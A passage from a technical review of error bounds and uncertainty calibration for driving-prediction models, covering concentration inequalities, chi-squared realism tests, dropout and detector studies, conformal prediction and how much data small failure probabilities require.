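A bound on overestimates of the gap alone is barely smaller. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of an error more than kσ from the mean on a given side is at most 1/(1 + k²), which gives a bound of 9.95σ for a δ of 1%. The earlier example of a vehicle that brakes hard one time in a hundred reaches this limit. The errors of the best single prediction have a standard deviation of 1.59 m, and the rare error is 15.84 m, or 9.95 standard deviations.

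The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality gives a smaller bound for distributions with a single peak and a finite variance. For k above 1.63, it limits the share of errors more than kσ from the mean to 4/(9k²). For a δ of 1%, the bound is 6.7σ, or 3.3 m. The inequality does not apply to the braking example, which has two peaks. At 9σ, the actual share of errors is 1%, higher than the 0.55% limit the inequality would give.

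The next table gives the bound that each distribution needs, and the bound that each inequality guarantees, in multiples of σ.

| δ | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | 99%/1% mixture | Vysochanskij–Petunin | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 2.98 | 4.47 |
| 1% | 2.58 | 3.37 | 2.15 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 7.46 | 11.7 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.89 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
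| 1 in a million | 4.89 | 75 | 27.6 | 667 | 1,000 |

At a δ of one in a million, the inequalities give bounds of 333 m and 500 m for the car, although its sensor reaches only 200 m. They are most useful at a δ of about 1%, where their bounds are two to three times as large as the Student-t errors require. The mixture requires a larger bound than the Student-t at 0.1% but a smaller one at one in a million, so the order of the distributions depends on δ.

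### Estimating σ from heavy-tailed errors

All of these bounds use σ, which is hard to estimate when the errors have heavy tails. The estimate comes from an average of squared errors, and squaring halves the tail index. If the errors have a tail index of 3, their squares have an index of 1.5, which means a finite mean but an infinite variance. An average normally approaches its true value at the rate 1/√n, but *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) notes that this rate does not hold when the averaged values have infinite variance.

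*Asymptotic results for sample autocovariance functions and extremes* (2010) proves, for a class of processes with values correlated over time, that the average square converges when the tail index a is between 2 and 4. Its error shrinks like n^(−(1−2/a)), which is n^(−1/3) for an index of 3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) says that the observed second moment in such cases "will almost never converge to its value", which is too strong if taken literally.

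In samples of realistic size, the estimated standard deviation is usually somewhat too low and occasionally much too high. About 1 in 2,400 of the Student-t errors with ν = 3 lies beyond 10σ, and these errors contribute 13% of the variance. Two out of three test sets of 1,000 errors contain no such errors. If a set with an estimated σ of 0.5 m gains a single error of 20 m from a wrong match, the estimate rises to about 0.8 m.

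The problem is milder when the kurtosis is finite, but it remains. For n independent errors, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about √((kurtosis − 1)/n). With 10,000 errors, this is 1.4% for a normal distribution and 8.7% for the 99%/1% mixture. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) studies estimators that limit the influence of extreme observations, which can be more reliable than plain averages. When estimating a variance, the method uses the kurtosis to set this limit, but the kurtosis is infinite for a power law with an index of 4 or below.

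Confidence intervals do not reliably reveal the problem. Pernot simulated sets of 5,000 errors with correct σ and bootstrapped a 95% confidence interval for the average squared normalised residual, recalculating the average on many random resamples of the data. With Student-t residuals, the intervals became unreliable below about ν = 6, and at ν = 2.1 they contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

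One of the 33 materials data sets, with 5,905 predictions of elastic properties, shows the opposite failure. Five very large errors raise its average squared normalised residual to about 820, when it should be 1. The data set still passed the calibration test because those errors also made the confidence interval extremely wide. For this data set, σ scaling would multiply every σ by about 29.

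## Testing whether a model's stated uncertainty matches its errors

Uncertainty realism is agreement between a model's stated uncertainties and its actual errors. The term comes from satellite tracking, where operators use the uncertainty in each object's position and velocity to calculate the probability of a collision. Position and velocity have three components each, so the uncertainty is a six-by-six covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each component's error and the covariance of each pair of errors.

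Poore, Aristoff and Horwood (2016), in *Covariance and Uncertainty Realism in Space Surveillance and Tracking*, distinguish two standards. Covariance realism requires the right mean and a covariance of the right size, shape and orientation. Uncertainty realism also requires the rest of the distribution, including the tails, to be right. Horwood and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure of uncertainty realism in *Beyond Covariance Realism* (2014). The two standards are equivalent if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution, a model that assumes a normal distribution but states σ correctly meets the first standard and fails the second.

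A realistic uncertainty is different from a cautious one. In *Covariance Realism Is Not Enough*, Carpenter complains that "realistic" has usually meant "larger" in satellite tracking. An overstated covariance can hide a danger by spreading the possible positions over so much space that the calculated probability of a collision falls.

### The chi-squared test

A single error is weak evidence about σ. If the car's stated σ is 0.5 m and its error is 1 m, σ may be too small, but normal errors are at least that large 4.6% of the time even when σ is correct. A test therefore has to pool many predictions, and dividing each error by its own σ to get a normalised residual makes them comparable. If the errors are normal and every σ is correct, the squared normalised residual follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom is the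 distribution of the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables.

For a model that predicts d numbers at once, with error vector e and stated covariance Σ, the corresponding quantity is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M² = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e.

To find its distribution, write Σ as LLᵀ and let w = L⁻¹e. If e is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, then w is normal with covariance

L⁻¹ Σ (L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹ L Lᵀ (L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

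The d components of w are therefore independent standard normal variables. M² = wᵀw is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d. This distribution does not depend on Σ, so distances for a nearby car in sunshine and a distant lorry in fog can go into the same histogram.

Suppose the car also estimates the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, and one prediction has normalised residuals of 2 for distance and −1 for sideways position. If the stated errors are uncorrelated, M² is 4 + 1 = 5, and 8% of predictions should have a larger value. If the stated correlation is 0.8, the two errors should usually have the same sign. Here they have opposite signs, so M² rises to 22.8, which only 1 prediction in 88,000 should exceed.

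The simplest test checks whether M² averages d. With d = 6 and 100 independent trials, the average of M²/d should lie between 0.82 and 1.20 in 99.9% of cases. This test can mislead, as Poore and colleagues showed by simulating a satellite in low orbit 1,000 times, with its position and velocity described by a standard set of orbital elements. The average stayed within its limits throughout, but the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, detected a mismatch after about 90 orbits. The average doesn't measure the shape of the distribution, so Student-t residuals with the right variance also pass the simpler test.

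Two calibration errors can also offset each other in an average. In *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*, Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck point out that standard measures, including one based on the average of M², can fail to detect miscalibration when predictions are biased. If the car overestimates the gap by 0.3 m on average, with a spread of 0.4 m, the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 m². A stated σ of 0.5 m matches this exactly and passes the test, although the bias is uncorrected and the spread is smaller than stated.

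Tests that compare whole distributions can miss the rare, large errors that matter for an error bound. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. If the two agree up to the 99% quantile, this gap cannot exceed one percentage point, however large the remaining errors are. Poore and colleagues prefer the Cramér–von Mises test because it is less affected by outliers than the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails. When the goal is to bound rare errors, this sensitivity to outliers is a reason to prefer the Anderson–Darling test.

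A rejection does not identify the cause. The predictions may be biased, the covariance may have the wrong size or orientation, or the errors may not be normal. The recorded true values may also be imprecise, in which case Poore and colleagues add the covariance of those values to the model's stated covariance before calculating M². Suppose timing errors in the labels cause position errors with a standard deviation of 0.45 m, the smallest that Justo Miro and colleagues found. Without the correction, a model whose σ of 0.5 m was exactly right would have an average squared normalised residual of about 1.8 instead of 1.

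### What log-likelihood measures

Researchers more often score a model by its Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is ln σ plus half the squared normalised residual. Models that output a variance are trained to minimise this quantity. It is a sound way to choose σ for a fixed set of predictions but a poor way to compare the uncertainties of different models, because a small σ lowers the ln σ term, and only an accurate model can have a small σ without a large residual term.

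Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and its stated standard deviation is also 0.5 m. Its average score is ln 0.5 + 0.5, or −0.19. A second model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, but its stated standard deviation is 0.1 m. Its average score is ln 0.1 + 2, or −0.30, which is better. If both models' errors are normally distributed, 1% of the first model's errors and 20% of the second's exceed 2.576 stated standard deviations.

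*Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (Sicking, Kister and colleagues, 2021) argues for using the chi-squared test on neural networks because a model with large errors can pass it if its stated uncertainty matches those errors, whereas log-likelihood reaches its minimum only for a perfect model whose σ approaches zero. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model is accurate enough to use.

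### Dropout on a small object detector

In work first presented at a workshop in 2019, Sicking and colleagues applied the test to SqueezeDet, a lightweight network that finds objects in camera images. They trained it on KITTI to predict the centre coordinates, width and height of a box around each object. They placed Monte Carlo dropout before the last convolutional layer, switching off half the units at random. They then used the mean and four-by-four covariance of the repeated outputs for each object to calculate M² for the labelled box.

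If the covariances were realistic, these distances would follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The test rejected this with a p-value close to zero. Sicking and colleagues also measured the distance of each output from the mean of its own set, and those distances did follow the expected distribution. So the outputs were close to normally distributed around their own mean, but their spread did not match the errors.

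**Size.** The outputs varied by only about a tenth as much as the real errors. Part of this shortfall follows from how dropout networks train. In their later work on Wasserstein dropout, Sicking and colleagues write the expected squared error of a randomly thinned network as

(mean output − y)² + variance of the outputs.

Minimising squared error reduces the variance directly, however noisy the data are. The covariance in the SqueezeDet test was calculated from the outputs alone, without the noise constant that Gal and Ghahramani add.

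Sicking and colleagues then rescaled the distances between outputs so that their variance matched that of the distances to the labelled boxes. The distances to the labelled boxes still had what the paper calls a fat tail, meaning one that fell more slowly than an exponential. This describes the tail of the squared distance, M², which is exponential when the errors are normal. Laplace errors, which are light-tailed, would also give M² a slower-than-exponential tail. The result therefore shows that large normalised errors were more common than a normal distribution allows, but not that the errors were heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

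A covariance also gives the direction in which an error is most likely to be large, for example that the width of a box is less certain than its height. Sicking and colleagues measured the angle between this direction and the actual error, and found that the angles were distributed almost as if the direction were random. In four dimensions, a random direction lies within 30° of a given axis only about 6% of the time, so the predicted direction was almost useless.

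The stated uncertainty was somewhat informative, since average errors grew with the covariance's determinant (a measure of its overall size) and with its largest element. Software could therefore use the dropout spread to identify the less reliable boxes, but not to estimate their errors in pixels.

To test an error bound, Sicking and colleagues compared the 2.576σ interval, which would contain 99% of normally distributed errors, with the empirical 99% quantile of the errors at different levels of stated uncertainty. The interval was too small, in some places by a large margin. They conclude that multiples of the standard deviation cannot bound these errors and recommend quantiles or tail means (the average size of the errors beyond a quantile). The shortfall alone is weak evidence of heavy tails, because an underestimated σ could also cause it. If σ were ten times too small, 80% of normal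 errors would fall outside 2.576σ. The tail that remained after rescaling is stronger evidence.

Sicking and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small network with dropout in only one layer, though they add that this setup is common. Their result provides little evidence about other ways of obtaining σ or about larger detectors.

The remaining tail could also come from errors in the estimated σ. If the dropout spread misestimates the true σ by a different factor for each object, the normalised errors can have a heavy tail even when each object's errors are normal, as in the variance mixture described earlier. A single rescaling factor cannot correct this. The random directions support this explanation, since a covariance with the wrong orientation must misestimate the variance along the actual error by different amounts for different objects. A better σ for each object would shorten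 the tail if misestimated variances cause it, but would do little if the errors themselves are not normal.

### Tests on newer detectors

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, applied the same criterion to two transformer-based detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar, that predict 3D boxes on nuScenes, a driving data set with ten object classes. For the three coordinates of each box's centre, they recorded the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of M² and chi-squared, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100.

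| Source of σ | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, six passes | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 84.6 | 76.0 |
| Variance output, as trained | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Variance output, rescaled for each class | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| The same, also adjusted for unfamiliar inputs | 6.7 | 7.1 |

If the errors are normal, a score of 92 means the true σ is five times the stated value, and a score of 13 means it is 15% above or below that value. Dropout again did badly, but on these detectors a trained variance output came much closer to the real errors. Dropout and ensembles scored poorly partly because of a difficulty specific to object detection. Software must first group the boxes from the six passes by object, and in crowded scenes it often merged neighbouring objects. Doubling the number of passes did not help.

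The low scores in the last rows are much less informative about the tail. With a largest gap of 6.7 points, between 0% and 7.7% of the errors could exceed a bound set at the chi-squared 99% quantile. The evaluation also excludes the largest errors, because it counts a detection as correct only if its centre lies within 2 m of a labelled object's centre. It counts an estimate that is wrong by 20 m as a false detection and a missed object instead.

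Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested the detectors on data with ten kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. In this test they measured the miscalibration area, which is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%. With σ rescaled for each class, the area for the centre coordinates rose from 1.7% to 3.8% for the camera detector and from 1.5% to 5.3% for the lidar detector. It rose less, to 3.5% and 4.0%, with the further adjustment for unfamiliar inputs. Coverage levels above 99% are only a hundredth of the range, so this measure too mostly reflects ordinary errors.

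Some measures also barely distinguish bad uncertainty estimates from very bad ones. Sicking and colleagues note in the Wasserstein dropout paper that the expected calibration error, which counts how many normalised residuals fall between successive normal quantiles, has an upper limit. It is almost the same whether σ is 10 or 100 times too small. They also use the Wasserstein distance between the normalised residuals and a standard normal distribution, which is roughly the average distance the residuals would have to move to match that distribution. For normal errors, this distance is 11 times larger when σ is 100 times too small than when it is 10 times too small.

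### Two averages that should agree

Many calibration checks use only averages of squares. One common check compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance. Another tests whether the mean squared normalised residual is 1. Both equalities hold for unbiased errors with the correct σ, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the two checks should give the same result. Pernot found that they gave different results on five of the nine sets of chemical and physical predictions described earlier.

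The next table shows these five. The relative gap is the root mean variance minus the root mean squared error, divided by the root mean variance. A set passes a check if the 95% confidence interval (in brackets) contains the target value.

| Predictions | Relative gap (target 0) | Mean squared normalised residual (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskites, random forest | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) | 0.89 (0.80 to 0.999) |
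| Diffusion, linear model | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20) |
| Perovskites, linear model | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.12) | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.30) |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.09 (0.001 to 0.16) | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Molecular energies | −0.26 (−0.68 to −0.001) | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.01) |

The first three sets pass the comparison of averages but fail the check on normalised residuals, and the last two do the reverse.

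A few large uncertainties can make the comparison between mean squared error and mean variance unreliable. Suppose the car makes 1,000 independent predictions with normal errors and correct σ. In 990 of them σ is 0.5 m, and in the other ten, made in dense fog, it is 10 m. The mean variance is 1.25 m², and those ten predictions contribute 80% of it. The mean squared error therefore depends mainly on ten errors, and it typically differs from the mean variance by about 36%. In the mean squared normalised residual, every prediction has the same expected weight, and the typical deviation from the expected value of 1 is 4.5%.

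Pernot tested this explanation by removing the predictions with the largest stated uncertainties, up to 10% of each set. The mean squared normalised residual always stayed within its original confidence interval. The relative gap moved outside its interval in three sets, the two from linear models and the one of molecular energies. The two checks agreed better on those three sets after he removed the top 5%.

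In Pernot's simulations with correct σ and normal errors, the check on normalised residuals correctly accepted about 95% of the sets, even when the stated variances had very heavy tails. The comparison of averages wrongly rejected more than 20% of the sets in the most extreme case, where the pooled errors had a tail index of 2. Pernot therefore recommends normalised residuals for checking average calibration.

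This advantage disappears when the normalised residuals themselves have heavy tails, as they do in the perovskite sets from the random forest and the Gaussian process. Pernot finds it hard to tell whether either set is calibrated. Pernot detects such cases with a skewness measure based on the difference between the mean and the median, which is less sensitive to outliers than ordinary skewness. Six of the nine sets exceeded the proposed safety limit for the stated variances, the squared errors or both, but only those two perovskite sets exceeded it for the squared normalised residuals.

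Grouping predictions by their stated σ can reveal a σ that is right only on average, but it does not solve the problem either. Pernot divided each set into 20 equal groups. This removed most of the tail in the stated variances, but the normalised residuals within the groups had tails about as heavy as before. For data with heavy-tailed errors, Pernot considers prediction intervals or full distributions the most promising replacements for standard deviations.

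## Quantiles as error bounds and the data they need

The smallest valid error bound for a given δ is the 1 − δ quantile of the absolute errors. A designer can estimate it from recorded errors without a standard deviation or an assumed distribution shape. But only a fraction δ of the errors exceeds that quantile, so estimating it for a small δ requires a lot of data.

### The pinball loss

Quantile regression trains a model to output a quantile instead of an average. Let r be the absolute error |y − ŷ| and B the bound. For each training example, the pinball loss is

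(1 − δ) · (r − B) if r > B, and δ · (B − r) otherwise.

With δ at 1%, each metre by which an error exceeds the bound costs 0.99, and each metre of unused margin costs 0.01. If B rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate 1 − δ for errors above B and grows at the rate δ for errors below it. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

δ · P(r ≤ B) − (1 − δ) · P(r > B) = δ − P(r > B).

This rate is negative when P(r > B) is above δ and positive when it is below δ, so the loss is lowest where P(r > B) = δ, which is the 1 − δ quantile. This holds for any continuous distribution of errors, including heavy-tailed ones.

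A single large error has little influence on B. The rate depends only on which side of B each error lies, so an error of 20 m has the same effect on B as an error of 2 m if both lie above it. A single error of 20 m can noticeably inflate the estimated σ, but it moves the 99% quantile by at most one place in the ranking.

A neural network can output B(x) for each input, so the bound can be larger in fog. It can also output two quantiles of the distance itself, such as the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles, which gives separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates. But a flexible network may overfit and place B(x) just above most training errors but too low for new ones. Testing on held-out data reveals this problem, and conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct it.

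### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the designer sets some data aside before training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute a score, such as the absolute error, for each of n held-out examples, called the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
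4. Take the k-th smallest as the bound, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 calibration errors and δ at 1%, k is 990, so the bound is the tenth-largest error.

The guarantee requires the n calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If no two scores are equal, the rank of the new score among all n + 1 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The new score is within the bound exactly when its rank is at most k. Therefore

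P(new score ≤ bound) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise this probability, and without ties the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1).

The proof uses only ranks, so neither heavy tails nor a bad model weakens the guarantee, although a bad model's bounds will be large.

The choice of score determines how the bound varies with the input. Absolute errors give the same bound for every input. Normalised residuals give a bound that is a multiple of the model's σ, and the multiplier comes from held-out data instead of the normal distribution. In conformalised quantile regression, the score is how far the true value falls outside the interval between two predicted quantiles, and it is negative when the value is inside. Calibration then widens or narrows every interval by the same amount.

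This kind of calibration can correct even a poor σ at moderate δ. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies it to ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty estimates for predicted vehicle positions. With both methods, coverage on new data came close to the 95% target.

### Unlucky calibration sets

The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new errors, but a manufacturer may calibrate once and use the same bound in every car. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent errors without ties, the true probability that a new error exceeds a calibrated bound follows a beta distribution. When (n + 1)δ is a whole number, this distribution has mean δ and variance δ(1 − δ)/(n + 2). With 999 calibration errors and δ at 1%, the true probability lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine calibration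 sets in ten.

That range is the same for every error distribution, but the corresponding range of bounds depends on the distribution. If the car's errors are normal with a σ of 0.5 m, the bound falls between about 1.2 m and 1.4 m. If they follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and the same σ, it falls between about 1.4 m and 2.1 m.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 49,787 nuScenes trajectories in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They predicted each vehicle's position after six seconds by assuming constant speed and heading, and the score was the distance between the predicted and actual positions. They drew 1,000 trajectories for calibration, tested the resulting 90% bound on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave a bound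 that covered at least 90% of the remaining errors.

A designer can protect against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher rank. When Long and colleagues calculated the required rank from the beta distribution, 89% of the sets reached 90% coverage, close to their target of nine in ten. The average bound rose only from 24.0 m to 24.8 m. A simpler formula raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to

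1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2n),

where β is the accepted probability of an unlucky calibration set. All 1,000 sets then reached 90% coverage, with an average bound of 26.8 m.

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies the simpler formula to a car following another. The method calibrates a bound on the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and turns it into an upper limit on the following car's own acceleration. In 10,000 simulated runs, each with a new calibration set, 99.97% met the safety target, although the method required only 85%. The limit was on average 5.9 m/s² higher than one based on the worst possible acceleration. The proof assumes that the acceleration of the vehicle ahead at each time step is independent of the previous one, whereas real drivers who start to brake usually keep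 braking.

### Coverage for each input

Even with a perfect calibration set, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, as opposed to conditional coverage, which holds for every input separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25.

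In the earlier example with fog in 10% of driving, the 99% conformal bound on absolute errors is 2.14 m, given plenty of calibration data. Almost no errors in clear weather exceed this bound, but 10% of errors in fog do.

No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution and still give useful bounds. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because the exact input has almost certainly never occurred before, so the data cannot rule out a sudden jump in the errors there.

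A weaker aim is to limit the exceedance probability to δ in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share p of driving. A marginal bound that errors exceed with probability at most p · δ achieves this, because even if every exceedance falls within one group of share p, the rate in that group is at most δ. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do substantially better in general.

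This protection requires a much larger bound when errors are heavy-tailed. To keep δ at 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of driving, the car needs a marginal bound that errors exceed at most 1 time in 10,000. That raises the bound from 1.29 m to 1.95 m if the errors are normal, but from 1.7 m to 8.1 m if they follow the Student-t distribution with ν = 3.

If the designer can name the important groups in advance, using a separate calibration set for each one needs less data. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for predictions up to eight seconds ahead on nuPlan, a data set with over 1,300 hours of driving. The table gives the average size of the region where the method predicts a vehicle will be.

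| Scenario | Area at 80% target | Area at 95% target | Measured coverage at 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m² | 529 m² | 99.0% |
| Roundabout | 41 m² | 390 m² | 96.5% |
| Lane change | 69 m² | 657 m² | 93.7% |
| Intersection | 303 m² | 1,313 m² | 95.8% |

Coverage was close to the target in most scenarios, but at intersections the 95% region was as large as a 36 m by 36 m square. The areas grew by a factor of 4 to 18 between the two targets, whereas for normal errors with a constant spread they would roughly double at most. Heavy tails could explain the difference, but so could variety within each scenario, since "normal driving" includes both stationary vehicles and vehicles in moving traffic. Coverage was also measured leniently, because a case counts as covered if the vehicle stays close to any of the several paths the model predicts, and a planner does not know in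 advance which one that will be.

Other methods aim for approximate conditional coverage without fixed groups. In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) divide them into those that improve the score, such as conformalised quantile regression, and those that change the calibration, for example by giving more weight to errors at similar inputs. They trace the remaining gap in coverage to errors in the learned score, the limited number of calibration examples, and a mismatch between the calibrated threshold and the right one for the input. Giving more weight to similar inputs reduces the mismatch but also reduces the effective number of calibration examples, which is a serious problem when δ is small.

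The same shortage of data makes conditional coverage hard to check. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides metrics for it, and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) estimates a given method's coverage at each input. But with δ at 1 in 10,000, even 10,000 prediction errors in fog would include only about one that exceeds the bound on average.

### Errors that are not exchangeable

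If conditions change after calibration, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. When Long and colleagues calibrated a 90% bound on vehicles that drove straight and applied it to vehicles that turned, coverage fell to 66.9%. The errors barely changed when they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, with a 90% quantile of 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. Engineers who look for distribution shift mainly in changes of place could therefore miss the more important change in manoeuvre.

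Long and colleagues restored coverage by assuming a limit on the shift. In one version, every error may grow by up to 5 m, and 5% of the errors may also change arbitrarily. The average bound for turning vehicles then rose from 20.3 m to 36.7 m, and average coverage reached 96.9%. The designer must supply both limits, and the share of errors that may change arbitrarily must be smaller than δ. For a δ of 10⁻⁸, this correction cannot handle a shift that makes even one error in 100 million arbitrarily large.

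Successive errors from one drive are not exchangeable either, because one wrong match can spoil many estimates in a row. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore uses one score per trajectory. The car could similarly record the largest error in each ten-second stretch, so that the bound would cover the whole stretch. An hour of driving would then provide 360 scores instead of 36,000, and even these would come from the same weather and much of the same road.

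### The smallest δ that the data can support

If δ is below 1/(n + 1), rounding up gives k = n + 1, which is more than the n calibration errors available, so Barber and colleagues define the bound as infinite. No finite bound could have the same guarantee, because the new error has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest of all, and nothing limits its size. A finite bound for a δ of 10⁻⁸ therefore requires about 100 million calibration errors. Extreme conformal prediction can give a finite bound with fewer by adding a model of the tail.

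A calibration set of the minimum size, n close to 1/δ, can still give a bound that is too low. The bound is then the largest of the n errors, and a new error exceeds it with probability greater than δ whenever all n errors fall below the 1 − δ quantile. This happens with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, or about 37% at that size. To reduce it to 5%, n must be about ln(20)/δ, or 3/δ.

This is the rule of three. It also applies to a bound chosen in advance. If no error exceeds the bound in about 3/δ independent trials, the probability of exceeding it is below δ with 95% confidence. One exceedance raises the requirement to about 4.7/δ trials, and two raise it to about 6.3/δ.

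The last column of the table assumes that the car collects one independent error every ten seconds.

| δ | Errors needed for a finite bound | Errors needed for 95% confidence | Driving time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | about 30,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | 347 days |
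| 1 in 100 million | 99,999,999 | about 300 million | 95 years |

A fleet of 1,000 cars could collect the data required in the last row in about five weeks of continuous driving, but only if the software and the driving conditions stayed the same.

The formula that Lee and colleagues use needs much more data than the problem itself requires. It requires √(ln(1/β)/2n) to be smaller than δ, so n grows like 1/δ² instead of 1/δ. Suppose the car must stay safe for ten seconds, or 100 time steps, with probability 99%, and the designer wants 95% confidence in the calibration set. Under Lee and colleagues' conditions, δ must be about 1 in 10,000 for each step and β must be 0.05/100, which requires about 380 million samples. About 76,000 are enough if the designer instead uses the largest error and the exact probability (1 − δ)ⁿ.

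*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) illustrates the difference. It constructs regions for a vehicle's future position, with δ at 5% and a one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky calibration set. It uses 2,000 simulated calibration points, where the simpler formula would require 2,764. Over 500 runs, the lowest measured coverage was 95.4%. Such results are good evidence for conformal bounds at moderate δ, but the recent trajectory studies described here all use δ between 5% and 20%, so they don't test smaller values.

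### The highD study

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested whether the uncertainty models of that time could support a much smaller δ. They studied predictions of where other vehicles will go, where δ is the probability of a safety violation in each ten-second plan. The lowest δ they found in earlier work was 0.001, at which a car would have a violation about every three hours. They estimated from US traffic data that human drivers achieve less than 10⁻⁷, and set 10⁻⁸ as the target.

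Their data came from highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut these into ten-second pieces, with the first two seconds as input and the rest as the future to predict. Several choices made the task easier than real driving:

- For every test trajectory, the training set contained others that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds, in similar surrounding traffic. The models therefore never had to generalise to unfamiliar situations.
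- The models received the lane in which the vehicle would end up.
- An error counted only if it occurred within two seconds, on the assumption that the car would then make a new plan.

The best-fitting normal distribution gave roughly correct bounds down to a δ of about 0.01. At smaller values, vehicles left the predicted region far more often than stated. Mixtures of two, three or four normal distributions did no better at low δ. The normal bounds were also too large to be practical, because a region of five standard deviations, for a δ of about 10⁻⁷, extended into the neighbouring lanes.

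Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on artificial two-dimensional data. With normal data, the fitted normal distribution predicted the exceedances well. When they added noise that was not uniform, exceedances at low δ were about ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training data did not help. With uniform noise, exceedances were less frequent than predicted, so fitting a distribution of the wrong shape can make the error bound either too low or too high.

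The quantile method used the smallest convex region that contained a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories. It was much more accurate than the normal distribution for δ above 0.1, but quickly became less accurate as δ fell. On artificial normal data with a million training points, it was accurate only down to a δ of about 0.001.

Part of this last shortfall probably comes from the method rather than a lack of data. A million points include about 100 beyond the 99.99% quantile, enough to estimate a single threshold fairly well. But the method used the same points to choose the region's shape and to measure its coverage, which makes the region too small. Conformal calibration on separate data would remove this bias but not the 1/(n + 1) limit.

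Cheng and colleagues then varied the amount of driving data and recorded the smallest δ at which the stated and observed exceedance rates still agreed within a fixed tolerance. This δ was inversely proportional to the amount of data, with an r² of 0.995, and the pattern was the same on different motorways. By extrapolation, a reliable δ of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all cars and lorries in the United States together drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

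That projection extends several orders of magnitude beyond the measurements, so it is only a rough indication. It is also far above the amount required by the rule of three, which is 300 million independent ten-second trajectories, or about 83 million kilometres at 100 km/h. Much of the difference is probably because the study fits a separate region to each traffic situation, while the rule of three concerns how one bound performs on average over all driving.

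Scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all observed trajectories and calculates how often a new one will leave it, gave valid but cautious bounds. It predicted that vehicles would leave the regions in 14% of cases, and they did so in about 5%. With 40,000 trajectories from similar situations, the smallest δ it reached was about 10⁻⁴. Models that generate random trajectories would need almost two months per decision to reach a δ of 10⁻⁸, because this requires 100 million samples at 0.05 seconds each.

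### What the sample-complexity bound leaves open

Cheng and colleagues argue that no other method can improve on this scaling. They treat an error bound as a classifier that separates trajectories inside a region from those outside it, and cite a theorem from learning theory. The number of examples must grow at least in proportion to

(1/δ) · ln(1/δ) + V/δ,

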